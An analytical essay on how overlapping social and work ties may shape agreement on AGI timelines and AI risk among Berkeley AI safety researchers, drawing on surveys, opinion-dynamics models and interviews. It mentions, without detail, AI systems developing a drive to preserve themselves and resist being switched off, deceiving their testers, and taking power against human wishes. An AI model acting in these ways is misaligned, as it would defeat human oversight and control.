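Even so, definitions probably don't account for the whole gap. The online forecasters and the AI researchers considered nearly the same event, yet half the forecasters expected it by 2030, while the median researcher gave it a 20% chance by 2048. The forecasters answered more than a year later, after new models had come out, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. A commenter on the Summit results thought the difference between the attendees and the AI researchers came mostly from who answered. If so, people in and around the community agree with each other on timelines more than they agree with the rest of the field.

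### Do views on different questions go together?

Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the link was modest. The correlation between their AGI year and their risk estimate was −0.25, so differences in timelines account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.48 and 0.01.

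Timelines were more closely related to strategy. The organisers asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into preventing AI systems from taking power against human wishes. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. However, some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, while others may have wanted more of everything. Attendees were less divided on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it.

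People who hardly know each other can also share the same combination of views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 AI experts and surveyed 111, two thirds of them academics. Those who thought people overstate catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always switch them off. Other experts tended to believe both that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field called these two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The beliefs go together because an AI without goals has no reason to resist being switched off, so there is less to fear.

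The ten safety researchers in Field's sample came mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge, England. They held the second outlook more strongly than the academics did, at least on some questions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.29 on the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while the academics averaged 2.93. But they agreed only slightly more that AI will develop a drive to preserve itself (3.71 against 3.35). Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Still, people can come to hold similar combinations of views without living in Berkeley, perhaps because they have read similar arguments.

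### Two groupings within the community

A writer on LessWrong thought that views on AGI were "suspiciously correlated", as if people had picked them up from friends and popular essays. A reader replied that this would be hard to disprove. The writer also thought that two groups had most influenced thinking about AI risk.

One group formed around MIRI and LessWrong. It includes Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and the campaign groups Control AI and Pause AI. Its members tend to think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop the development of advanced AI. The other group formed around Constellation, Redwood Research, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its members tend to improve existing safety techniques and cooperate with AI companies to get the best outcome from the industry's current path.

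The writer contrasted both with the researchers around Epoch AI, who tended to expect longer timelines and a slower take-off, were more optimistic about alignment, and worried about too much regulation. One of these researchers replied that he had moved towards shorter timelines some years earlier, so at least part of the description was already out of date.

The two main groups differ most on alignment difficulty and strategy. In the 2021 survey, MIRI staff were much more pessimistic than people at other organisations, which fits that description, but the survey was too small to confirm it. The writer also noted that most people within each group disagree on many important questions.

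Other readers questioned how the groups were divided. One thought the safety researchers at Google DeepMind were at least as close to Constellation and Redwood as Anthropic's safety researchers were, and that Anthropic as a whole was much less worried about misaligned AI than people at Constellation. Another would have counted Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Constellation as three separate groups. A third bet that people within the Google DeepMind and Constellation groups differed more from each other than the two groups did on average. DeepMind's headquarters are in London, so if its safety team does resemble Constellation, the resemblance can't come from working in the same building every day.

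The groups don't match shared offices either. MIRI and Epoch AI's director have both spent time at Constellation, yet the writer put the three organisations in different groups. Regular contact evidently did not bring them to the same view, although it may have narrowed their disagreements.

If the description is roughly right, a survey of the whole community could miss strong agreement within groups of members. Suppose 50 people put the risk of catastrophe near 80% and another 50 put it near 20%. The survey average would be 50%, which nobody believes, and the wide spread would look like independent thinking. But if most friendships, jobs and grants connected people in the same group, connected pairs would agree closely and unconnected pairs would often be about 60 points apart.

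## How can overlapping ties draw opinions together?

People who share a building can disagree for years, so contact alone doesn't bring views together. Overlapping ties might do more than ordinary contact because they change how often a person hears a claim, how easily they can tell whether two people got it from the same source, and whose views they absorb on several questions at once. Economists and sociologists have modelled each of these effects and tested some of them in villages, laboratories and opinion surveys. None of this research is about AI safety researchers, so it can show how overlapping ties could produce agreement in Berkeley but not how much agreement they have produced there.

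### Reinforcement

Nora has one tie at home and one at work. She could live and work with Felix, or live with Felix and work with someone else. Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared these two arrangements in general form and found that which one spreads a claim better depends on how many exposures a person needs before accepting it.

Suppose 5% of people in the community believe some claim, so any contact of Nora's believes it with probability $p = 0.05$. A believer mentions it through each tie with probability $q = 0.5$ in a given month. If both ties are to Felix, the chance that Nora hears the claim at least once is

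$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] = 0.05 \times 0.75 = 0.0375.$$

If the ties are to two different people, the probability is $1-(1-pq)^2$, or about 0.049. Separate contacts are better for spreading news, which takes only one exposure. If Felix hasn't heard the news, Nora misses it both at home and at work, and if he has, hearing it from him again adds nothing.

A contested belief that takes two exposures is instead more likely to spread through the overlapping tie. Felix supplies both exposures with probability $pq^2 = 0.0125$. Two separate people do so with probability $p^2q^2$, about 0.0006, which is lower because both of them have to be believers. The overlapping tie is 20 times as likely to deliver two exposures, although both arrangements give Nora the same number on average.

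That advantage holds only while believers are rare. Once a belief is common, one of Nora's other contacts has probably mentioned it already. She then needs only one more exposure, as she would for news, so two separate contacts are better again. Suppose she has six other contacts, with one tie to each, and needs two exposures within the month.

| Share of people who believe the claim | Chance that the six others supply no exposure | Chance that they supply exactly one | Nora accepts it, both ties to Felix | Nora accepts it, ties to two people |
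|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 13% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 12% | 30% | 73.4% | 74.5% |

With these numbers, overlap switches from helping a belief spread to hindering it when about 29% of people believe the claim. Overlap makes Nora 50% more likely to accept a rare belief, but lowers her chance of accepting a common one by only about a percentage point. If real communities work like this, overlapping ties matter more for whether a minority view gets started than for how widely a popular one spreads.

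Chandrasekhar and colleagues proved the general result for low and high rates of belief and transmission, and found that the effect can switch back and forth at rates in between. The reversal happens only if a person has more ties than the number of exposures they need. If Nora had only these two ties, nobody else could supply the first exposure, and the overlapping tie would always be better for a belief that takes two exposures. The researchers also simulated the process on real village networks, 500 times for each village, letting people drop a belief at some rate. For news, more overlap consistently went with less spread. For beliefs that took two exposures, more overlap went with more spread when few people believed and less when many did.

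Two of the model's assumptions matter when applying this to Berkeley. The model counts how many messages Nora hears, regardless of who sends them. If she gives less weight to something Felix tells her a second time, as many people would, the advantage of the overlapping tie shrinks, and it disappears if she counts only how many different people she hears from. The model also treats her contacts' beliefs as independent. If her housemate and her colleague live together and always agree, having both contacts is no different from having one. Where everyone's friends already know each other, adding more ties between the same pairs may therefore change less than the example suggests.

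The model also assumes that bringing up the claim at breakfast doesn't make a believer less likely to bring it up at work. Felix might instead feel that he has already made his point. But in the example, the overlapping tie would be better for news only if he raised the claim in both places less than 1.25% of the time.

### Evidence from villages in India and Honduras

The Indian data come from the 143 Karnataka villages, with nearly 30,000 households, where most kinds of relationship tended to overlap and caste and distance hardly predicted who dealt with whom. In each of 68 of these villages, researchers told three or five randomly chosen people about a promotion. Anyone who phoned in to register had a chance to win cash or a mobile phone, and one person's registration didn't reduce another's chance. The researchers then counted the calls, which averaged about nine per village.

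Villages made more calls when the people who heard first were well placed in the network, especially the advice network. Overlap weakened that effect. Starting with people who were one standard deviation better placed added about 0.052 calls per household in villages with less overlap than the median, but only about 0.013 in villages with more, a gap that would rarely arise by chance ($p = 0.022$). Villages with more overlap also made fewer calls overall, but that difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.16$).

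This is decent evidence that overlap slows the spread of news. The researchers randomly chose who heard first, but they couldn't randomly assign overlap, so the villages may have differed in other ways. The trial doesn't test how contested beliefs spread, because people don't need persuasion from several friends to enter a free draw. The argument about contested beliefs depends on the proofs and simulations.

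In the trial, a starting person's position in the caste network, a proxy for actual ties, predicted calls less well than their position in any other layer, and its estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. But adding caste to the data on actual ties improved the predictions, perhaps because people pass news on more readily within their caste. By analogy, if two effective altruists in Berkeley talk to each other, their shared label may help to predict what they pass on.

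The Honduran research studied ideas that take more persuasion than a prize draw. In 110 villages, community health workers visited randomly chosen households for 22 months to discuss the care of mothers and babies. In *Multiplex Networks Provide Structural Pathways for Social Contagion in Rural Social Networks*, Yongren Shi, Edo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis mapped 11 kinds of tie to find which ones carried the advice beyond those households. For each kind, they calculated how many of the shortest paths between villagers would become longer or break without it.

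Ties between closest friends mattered most. Removing them would have disrupted about 35% of the routes, more than three times the figure for ties between people who spend free time together. One reason is that 54% of closest-friend ties connected villagers who had no other kind of tie to each other. That 54% is partly due to the survey's wording, which didn't allow villagers to name a parent, partner or sibling as a closest friend.

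The researchers then estimated how many people would have known the right answers without each layer of ties. One question was when to give a pacifier to a baby under six months, and the health workers had advised against doing so. Removing closest-friend ties lowered the predicted share of correct answers by up to 1.16 percentage points, or about 179 of 15,398 people. When the researchers reversed the ties, so that advice flowed from the person who named a friend to the friend they named, the loss was only 0.15 points. This fits the idea that people learn from those they look up to or trust, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

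These are small effects, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated what each kind of tie causes. They analysed in detail only three topics on which the advice had clearly spread. They measured outcomes by villagers' own answers about their knowledge, attitudes and practice, such as whether they had made a birth plan. Ties through which people gave health advice carried more of the advice than their position in the network would suggest, while free-time ties in similar positions carried almost none.

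Both studies suggest that ties that don't overlap carry ideas to new people. In Berkeley, friendships across workplaces could do this, while a tie between two colleagues who live together mostly repeats what their household has already heard. Together with the reinforcement model, this suggests that small groups would adopt contested views early and keep them, and that those views would have fewer routes to other groups. The result would look like the MIRI and Constellation groupings, with agreement inside each group and wide disagreement between them.

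One weakness of the analogy is that the Honduran villages are isolated by mountains and people there learn from each other mostly face to face, while almost everyone in the Bay Area community can read a new LessWrong post within hours. Overlapping ties would therefore do little to slow news in the Bay Area, but they could still affect which posts people talk about over dinner and which claims they hear often enough to accept.

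### Double counting

Suppose Nora's own reading of the arguments points to AGI in 2045. Over one week her housemate, a colleague and someone at the fund that pays her each mention 2030. Without telling her, all three have taken the date from the same essay. If Nora treats the three as separate estimates and gives all four dates equal weight, she arrives at

$$\frac{2045 + 2030 + 2030 + 2030}{4} \approx 2034.$$

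If Nora knew that there was only one other estimate, she would average two numbers and arrive at 2037 or 2038. Repetition alone moves her answer almost four years earlier, to 2034. That answer would be reasonable if the three had worked out their dates separately, but Nora can't tell whether they did.

Overlapping ties make the mistake more likely. A housemate, a colleague and a funder who belong to three unrelated circles probably have different sources. If the three eat lunch together, there is a good chance that one of them persuaded the others. Nora could even count Felix three times, since she hears from him in three roles.

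DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, called the failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, each person starts with a private estimate of an unknown number. In every round, people report their current estimates to whoever listens to them, and everyone averages what they hear as if all of it were new. This is reasonable in the first round, when all of it is new. From the second round on, the reports include information that the listener has already heard from someone else or supplied themselves. As a result, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are.

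The averaging rule is older, and goes by the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot. If $x_j(t)$ is person $j$'s opinion in round $t$, and $M_{ij}$ is the weight person $i$ gives to it, then

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where each person's weights add up to one. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, explains why such a group ends in agreement. As long as everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners, and the chains don't all cycle in step, any remaining disagreement makes somebody moderate their view within a few rounds. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones, $\sum_i c_i x_i(0)$. Person $i$'s influence satisfies $c_i = \sum_j c_j M_{ji}$, so people have influence if influential people listen to them.

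Modest deference to one person can therefore give that person a lot of influence. Suppose every other member of a group gives a writer's view a weight of 10%, while the writer gives 10% to the rest of the group and 90% to their own view. The writer's influence $c$, the share of the group's final opinion that comes from the writer's starting opinion, must satisfy $c = 0.1(1-c) + 0.9c$, which gives $c = 0.5$ whether the group has 20 members or 2,000. A large group that averages its members' views can get very close to the truth, but as Golub explains, only if each member's influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The 2022 survey of deference on timelines didn't measure how much weight respondents gave the people they named, or whom those people listened to, so it can't show whether anyone in the community has influence like the writer's.

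Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested whether people make this mistake. Groups of four tried to guess a hidden number. Each person got a private clue, and all four clues were equally reliable. In each of 16 rounds, they sent their current estimate to some of the others. They earned more the closer their estimates were to the number, and a diagram always showed them who received whose estimates. Each group played four times, with a new number and new clues each time.

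In one network, the four players sat in a ring and exchanged estimates with their two neighbours. Averaging introduces no bias there because each clue is repeated equally often, and the players' estimates moved towards giving all four clues equal weight. In the other network, person 1's estimates reached all three others, but person 2's reached only person 3. DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts that the four clues should end up with weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, although a perfect reasoner would give each 25%. Persons 3 and 4 each had two listeners, but the model gives person 4 almost twice the influence because one of those listeners was person 1, whom everybody heard. The players' estimates moved in the predicted direction, and with practice the weights came close to the predicted ones.

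An earlier experiment by another team had instead found that people who listened to many others had the most influence. Brandts and colleagues repeated the exercise with that team's network and again got results that fitted persuasion bias. They also describe an experiment by Enke and Zimmermann in which many participants treated reports from a common source as if they were independent. Laboratory evidence for double counting is therefore fairly good, but it is less clear who gains influence from it.

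It is harder to say how much double counting goes on in Berkeley. The players could send each other only numbers, but Nora can ask her colleague where 2030 came from, and a single answer would remove most of the problem. Some people in the community also deliberately state their independent impressions separately, which helps avoid double counting. But the players double-counted even though they had a diagram of their network and only four people to keep track of. Nobody in the Bay Area has such a diagram, and people forget where they picked up a number.

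### How separate questions line up

Averaging can also make views on unrelated questions become correlated. Suppose four people live in two houses, two in each. Each person estimates the number of years until AGI and the risk of catastrophe, and the two estimates are initially uncorrelated across the four people. Each person then gives a weight of 0.45 to their own view, 0.45 to their housemate's and 0.05 to that of each person in the other house.

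| Person | Timeline at the start | Risk at the start | Timeline after one round | Risk after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First house, resident A | 4 years | 70% | 8.4 years | 48% |
| First house, resident B | 12 years | 30% | 8.4 years | 48% |
| Second house, resident C | 6 years | 10% | 11.6 years | 32% |
| Second house, resident D | 18 years | 50% | 11.6 years | 32% |

For resident A's timeline, the sum is $0.45 \times (4 + 12) + 0.05 \times (6 + 18) = 8.4$. After a single round of conversation, shorter timelines correlate perfectly with higher risk, although nobody has argued that one implies the other. Housemates have evened out their differences on both questions, and only the differences between the houses remain. Knowing which house a person lives in is now enough to know their view on both.

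The correlation is perfect partly because the example is so small. Any two points lie on a straight line. It also depends on housemates giving each other's views as much weight as their own. If each person instead gives a weight of 0.6 to their own view and 0.3 to their housemate's, the views still line up, but a little more slowly, with a correlation of about −0.50 after one round, −0.89 after two and −0.98 after three.

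DeMarzo and colleagues showed that this happens in general, and that opinions on many issues converge to a single spectrum, like the one from left to right in politics. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) contains a proof for a single issue that makes the reason clearer. Differences of opinion in a network fade at different speeds. Those between people who talk constantly fade first, and the pattern that fades most slowly is usually a split between parts of the network that have little contact. After enough rounds, person $i$'s opinion on question $k$ is approximately

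$$x_i^k(t) \approx a^k + b^k \lambda^t v_i .$$

Here $a^k$ is the view the group is heading towards, $\lambda$ is the share of the slowest-fading difference that survives each round, and $v_i$ is the person's place on the spectrum. The starting opinions affect $a^k$ and $b^k$, which can differ between questions, but $v_i$ depends only on who listens to whom, so the same people end up at the same ends on every question. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and $v_i$ is 1 in one house and −1 in the other.

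Which views end up together depends on the chance starting positions. If the residents of the two houses had started with each other's risk estimates, timelines and risk would still have been uncorrelated at first, but the house with shorter timelines would have become the less worried one. This offers a rough way to tell this process from reasoning. If the same combination of views keeps appearing in groups that have little contact with each other, chance starting positions are a poor explanation.

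Researchers have also modelled the alternative, in which one view does bear on another. *Consensus and Disagreement of Heterogeneous Belief Systems in Influence Networks* (2018) gives each person a "logic matrix", a table of how much their view on each topic depends on their views on the others. Somebody whose risk estimate depends heavily on their timelines will become more worried when their timelines shorten, whoever their friends are. Porter (2026) takes a similar approach in *DeGroot Dynamics on Multiplex Networks with Directed and Acyclic Interlayer Connectivities*, where "multiplex" refers to several topics, not several kinds of relationship. In that model, opinions on some topics shape opinions on others, as voters' views on issues shape their views of candidates. Views on timelines plausibly shape views on strategy in the same way.

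The evidence that opinions line up along a single spectrum is weak. *An indirect test of the persuasion bias* (Page, 2020) used a large survey of French opinions on a wide range of issues, taken just before a presidential election. If persuasion bias had shaped those opinions, one dimension should have captured most of the differences, but the answers were far from one-dimensional. A country is a hard test for the model, since most voters never talk to each other and new issues arrive before opinions on the old ones have settled. But the simple model also doesn't fit the 2026 summit, where the correlation between timelines and risk estimates was only −0.25 in a much smaller and better-connected group.

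In the model, opinions on different questions are also most closely correlated when little disagreement remains. After ten rounds in the example, the two houses differ by less than half a year and about two percentage points. The correlation is still perfect, but any random variation in survey answers would hide it. Averaging within a community therefore poorly explains large, lasting disagreements that line up across several questions, such as those between the MIRI and Constellation groups. Explaining those disagreements requires something that keeps the groups apart.

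### When friends and opinions change together

One possible explanation is that people choose their friends partly by their opinions. In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy looked for links between politics and lifestyle among 22,572 pairs of answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They found many, and age, education and similar traits didn't explain most of them. Writing for LSE (2015), they also argued that it would be hard to imagine a separate explanation for each of the 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations.

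Their own explanation came from a computer model in which people seek out others like themselves and become more like those they spend time with. Suppose liberals are slightly more likely to enjoy lattes. People who share politics talk more, so a liberal hears a little more praise of lattes. Liberals soon have coffee in common as well as politics, which gives them another reason to talk. The two processes reinforce each other, and a tiny initial difference grows into a stereotype.

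Others doubt that the stereotypes are so arbitrary. The news report *Liberals do drink more lattes* (2018) describes a study by the political scientist Diana Mutz, who traced the latte habit to attitudes towards globalisation. Liberals were more open to globalisation, and so to a drink that people associate with Europe, while conservatives were warier of foreign products of all kinds. If she is right, at least one of the famous correlations has a substantive cause, though her study leaves thousands of others unexplained.

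In Berkeley, the feedback loop would run through housing and jobs as well as friendship. A researcher who is somewhat more worried about AI than average might join a similarly worried organisation, move in with colleagues, become more worried, and later look for a new job among people who share that view. A slight preference for like-minded people at each step would be enough to draw opinions together. A survey from a single date couldn't show how much of the agreement came from people choosing like-minded friends and how much came from friends influencing each other.

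### What the models leave out

All of these models treat opinions as quantities that people pass around, and leave out people's reasons for holding them. In the averaging model, the weights depend on the person, so a housemate's bad argument counts for as much as a colleague's good one. Nobody in that model can end up with a view more extreme than the most extreme one at the start, though this can happen in real discussions. If Nora puts the risk at 30% because AI systems might deceive their testers, and Felix puts it at 30% because companies are racing each other, each may reasonably end up above 30% after hearing the other's reason. An observer who saw only the numbers might mistake this exchange of arguments for mutual reinforcement.

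The basic model also leaves out new evidence, since all the information is present at the start and people only redistribute it. If a new AI system shifted everyone's timelines equally, the gaps between people would stay the same, but new evidence that people interpret differently would keep widening disagreements that averaging was narrowing. The models don't distinguish between what people believe and what they are willing to say either, so they can't represent someone who agrees at dinner but privately disagrees.

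Stubbornness, meaning a lasting weight on one's own initial opinion, changes the results most. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) starts from the known result that opinions converge fully when nobody is stubborn. If each of the four housemates in the two-house example instead gives 20% weight in every round to their initial view and 80% to the average that the rule prescribes, they never reach agreement. Their timelines settle between about 8 and 12 years and their risk estimates between about 30% and 50%, with a correlation of about −0.52 between the two. Greater stubbornness would weaken the correlation further. The summit's modest −0.25 is therefore compatible with some averaging among people who hold on to their own judgement, but equally compatible with a weak logical connection and no averaging.

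People also differ in how quickly they change their minds, which affects whose view prevails. Suppose Nora says 2030 and Felix says 2040, and neither keeps being pulled back towards their first answer. In each conversation, Nora moves halfway towards Felix's current date, while he moves only a tenth of the way towards hers. They end up agreeing on 2038, because his starting view gets five-sixths of the weight and hers gets one-sixth. Felix can have this much influence without knowing more than Nora or having more listeners, because he changes his mind more slowly.

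## What does disagreeing cost when friends are also colleagues?

In the averaging models, people report the opinions they hold, but Nora might not. Suppose she comes to think that Felix's new project will do more harm than good, because it will help AI companies move faster. If she tells him and he takes it badly, things could become tense at home and at work, and she could end up with less money, so she may decide not to tell him.

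### The price of one remark

Let $q$ be the chance that a critical remark sours a relationship, and $v_\ell$ what the tie in layer $\ell$ is worth to the person who makes the remark. If one quarrel damages every tie between the two people, the expected cost of speaking is

$$C = q \sum_{\ell} v_\ell,$$

where the sum covers every layer in which they have a tie. Say that each tie is worth 10 points to Nora and that $q$ is 10%. Criticising a colleague whom she sees only at work then has an expected cost of 1 point, while criticising Felix costs 3. If she expects the remark to do 2 points' worth of good, she will make it to the colleague and keep it from Felix.

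The argument fails if people can keep a quarrel at work from affecting their life at home, because then only one tie is at risk. It also fails if closeness makes quarrels much less likely. Felix has known Nora for years, and may see that she means well where the colleague would take offence. But if Felix and Nora have three equally valuable ties, she risks less by criticising him only if he is less than a third as likely as the colleague to take offence.

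When people keep quiet about disagreements, a group appears to agree more than it does. Suppose six of ten friends at a dinner privately think it is fine to work at an AI company and four think it is harmful. If three of those four say nothing and everyone else speaks, 86% of the stated opinions are in favour, compared with 60% of the private ones, although nobody has lied. A guest who gives weight to other people's opinions may then move towards the majority without having heard a new argument.

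People at both ends of a range of opinion may keep quiet. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the example of a group that mostly wants a minimum wage of $15 an hour, where someone who wants no minimum and someone who wants $40 may both feel pressure to moderate their views. Similarly, if friends who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and at 95% both kept quiet, the average of the views others heard might still be close to the group's true average, but the disagreement would look much smaller than it is.

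### Twenty-three stories from Berkeley

*The Seeker's Game*, the collection of interviews that includes the newcomer's office party and Fang's search for friends outside effective altruism, gives the fullest account of such silence. Its writer went to Berkeley in February 2023, after a friend mentioned "corrupting forces" in the Bay Area. The writer formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of them involved in AI alignment to some extent. The prepared questions covered opinions people found hard to voice, topics social pressure made hard to think about, and attitudes to Berkeley's dominant narratives.

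The published stories are based on interviews with about ten people. The writer condensed notes into short narratives, hid identifying details and asked participants to check the results. Some sent several rounds of corrections, while others hardly commented, and the writer admitted filling some gaps and perhaps steering the answers. Because the stories came out months after the interviews, the writer noted above each one whether the person still endorsed it. The people in these stories kept quiet about different things.

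| Invented name | What he kept to himself | What he feared | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | A friend's work at an AI company could turn out to be anything from insignificant to catastrophic | Awkwardness, harm to the friendship, being wrong | Endorsed more strongly |
| Taurus | Doubts about Anthropic's deal for computing power from Google, among friends who work at Anthropic | Friends wondering whose side he is on; hurting a later job application | Endorsed less for friends, unchanged for acquaintances |
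| Brabantio | His opinions on AI policy | Seeming to declare loyalty to a whole set of ideas | Withdrawn |
| Thurio | How bad the management was at a former employer | Burning bridges in a small field | Endorsed less |
| Seyton | Criticism of other people's alignment research | Long, draining disputes | Endorsed less |
| Aaron | Criticism of how effective altruism builds local groups | Hurting a former collaborator, and admitting his own part in it | Withdrawn |
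| William | Rejection of the shared hope for a future in which technology transforms humanity | Starting a culture war that distracts from urgent risks | Endorsed more strongly |
| Jupiter | Worry that social, romantic and work ties lead to favouritism | Spoiling the mood, or accidentally accusing someone | Unchanged |

Othello and Taurus come closest to Nora's position. Othello thought it would be unbearable to tell a friend that the friend might be destroying the world, especially as Othello wasn't sure. Taurus said he would speak up if he were certain his friends worked for a bad company. Both kept quiet partly because of doubt, so modesty may explain some of their silence. But doubt doesn't fully explain it, because people in this community regularly discuss questions on which nobody is certain.

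Brabantio, a young researcher without an established position, thought that if he gave an opinion on AI policy, people would assume he held a cluster of other views, some of which he rejected or hadn't heard of. If many people with mixed views keep quiet for this reason, those who do speak will mostly be people who accept the whole package. Views on separate questions would then seem more closely linked in conversation than they are in people's private opinions.

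Fang wanted to ask whether effective altruism was bad, and whether AI alignment had done more harm than good so far, but he found it hard even to think about these questions. Most of his friends and colleagues were part of the movement, and he feared they would stay only superficially involved with him if he left. He noticed himself flinching from the questions and disliked doing so. His social ties may have affected what he privately believed as well as what he said, and an anonymous survey would not reveal that.

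Romeo told the opposite story. He had come to Berkeley for an AI safety programme, and his first week felt like coming home. For years he had lived among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived, and now he was among people who took the question seriously. Another newcomer to AI safety wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that conversations with friends and family had lost some of their meaning, and that attempts to explain the subject sounded like a science fiction script. People who worry about AI can suffer socially outside the community for the same opinions that make them welcome inside it. Romeo's relief doesn't necessarily mean he felt pressure to agree, since he already agreed when he arrived.

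Participants stood by 11 of the 23 stories unchanged, endorsed three more strongly and six less strongly, and withdrew three. Five of the six stories that the writer classed as self-censorship at work were among those withdrawn or endorsed less strongly. Of the five about self-censorship in social life, participants endorsed two more strongly and one less strongly. Perhaps they had become more secure in their careers, while telling a friend something unwelcome was as hard as ever. But the writer warned that the two categories overlap, and some of the ten or so participants must have told more than one story, so the pattern could easily be chance.

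The 23 stories are about friends' jobs, former employers, policy, research priorities and the community itself. None is about hiding a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, or an estimate of how likely it is to kill people. On this evidence, silence is more likely to exaggerate agreement about strategy than about timelines.

The stories can't show how common such silence is, because the writer picked ones that seemed either representative or extraordinary and asked questions that prompted people to recall difficulties. The interviews also took place three months after FTX collapsed, when trust and money were both scarce. The writer later opened a poll to find out how typical the experiences were.

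Replies to *The Seeker's Game* give some outside support. One researcher, who estimated that more than 80% of their friends were effective altruists or close to the movement, had seen, wondered about or experienced situations like those in seven of its stories. The researcher partly blamed the mixing of personal and professional life, but didn't think it was the only cause or easy to fix. People who work 50 to 60 hours a week find it easiest to stay close to colleagues. The researcher also thought that many members felt they had nowhere else to go, because technical AI safety has one large hub in the Bay Area, a smaller one in Britain and a few university labs elsewhere. But the researcher also saw plenty of healthier-than-average behaviour, and had belonged to other communities where success depended more on personal relationships.

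### Pressure to hold particular views

In a discussion of why the Lightcone office closed in 2023, Habryka, who ran both the office and LessWrong, wrote that he felt a great need to adopt certain views, to show "good judgement" and to conform to a range of positions on knowledge and morality, because he thought he could not otherwise operate in the community. He blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, and thought the pressure had grown after FTX's collapse made funding scarcer.

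In notes from October 2022, Habryka reported that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley. Many told him that leaving, or keeping some distance from the core of the community, had improved their thinking. He said he didn't know whether the evidence supported these claims. People who leave a stressful place may feel they think better even if their work hasn't improved, and those who left and missed the conversation may have had less reason to tell him so.

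According to Habryka, several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments, or to threaten their writers. The posts made claims such as that OpenAI did not seem to take alignment seriously, or that researchers should work on enhancing human intelligence. Nobody who asked had first replied to the post with an argument. Habryka also felt strong pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the office, gave in to it, and later thought this had probably been a terrible mistake. Because he ran the forum and the office, he could pass the pressure on to others.

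Habryka raised the main objection himself. He suspected that he was gloomy partly because he had watched his social world become larger and more professional, and wrote that people in that position often invent fancy reasons for preferring the past.

The former trainee who felt that the office had more than tripled their speed of learning had a very different experience, but the two accounts are compatible. The trainee was comparing the office with a place that had no other alignment researchers. The people who confided in Habryka already knew the field and were comparing life inside the community with life at some distance from it. A crowded office could make it much easier to learn the field's arguments but harder to reject them.

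MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, has spent most of his career in Oxford, but he has described feeling what seemed like similar social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His greatest worry about his own beliefs was that they might have been very different in another social environment. He thought the difficulty came from one group trying both to find the truth and to change the world. To someone who thinks the end of the world is near, a person who disagrees is at best useless and may do harm by spreading misinformation.

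Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps that would all have to happen. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that this method is biased. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they wanted to give each approach some weight, but felt that their social circle expected them simply to accept Soares's argument. The two approaches can lead to very different numbers, so giving in to the pressure could have changed their forecast. A reader thanked them for the post and suggested that their circle was confusing several claims, such as that an argument is persuasive and that it settles the matter.

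Not everyone who disagrees feels such pressure. Another forum contributor, sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk, wrote that others had largely ignored their arguments but hadn't maligned or censored them much. A reader replied that the contributor's estimates of the risk were close to the median, and that people who think it tiny might feel more pressure. The contributor answered that their values differed a great deal from the usual ones. They would accept some extra risk in exchange for faster AI progress, and were largely comfortable with humans losing control. They said this on the movement's own forum, which suggests that at least some unorthodox views are safe to publish there, but it doesn't show whether they would be as safe to raise with a housemate who works on AI control.

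### Do members know what their friends think?

MacAskill also wrote that core researchers are often, though not always, more uncertain and more varied in their views than "the vibe" suggests. A group of about ten effective altruists reported something similar in a joint critique of the movement, drafted mostly before FTX collapsed. Each had reached most of the criticisms independently, and they only learned that others shared them by talking to each other. Many other people already agreed, or were easily persuaded once someone raised the criticisms in private. Agreement within the group was nearly guaranteed, since people who disagreed wouldn't have joined in writing the critique. Some who agreed in private may also have been polite to a friend, in which case they were no more candid in private than in public.

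People can also misjudge each other's views when nobody is hiding anything. In mid-2025 a LessWrong writer who had joined the rationalists in 2011 proposed that if the world still looked much the same in 2028, the community should reconsider its focus on doom. A reader objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. The writer hadn't known this, because almost everything they heard was about AGI arriving within the next few years.

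The reader was probably right about the dates, since attendees at the 2026 summit gave a median of 2033. Other replies attributed the misunderstanding to publicity. *AI 2027* had its own website and a video, and no scenario for 2035 was as vivid. The reader agreed that coverage favoured very short timelines, but thought this partly reasonable, because people need to act now if AI is coming very soon. Someone who learned the community's opinion from its best-known documents would therefore have expected AGI several years earlier than many members did, and thought them more certain than they were.

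### When one group supplies everything

In a few small groups, members' ties overlapped almost completely. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners. This probably made people franker, but it also means the essay is an insider's account. Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional" and counts perhaps half a dozen groups that developed very strange beliefs.

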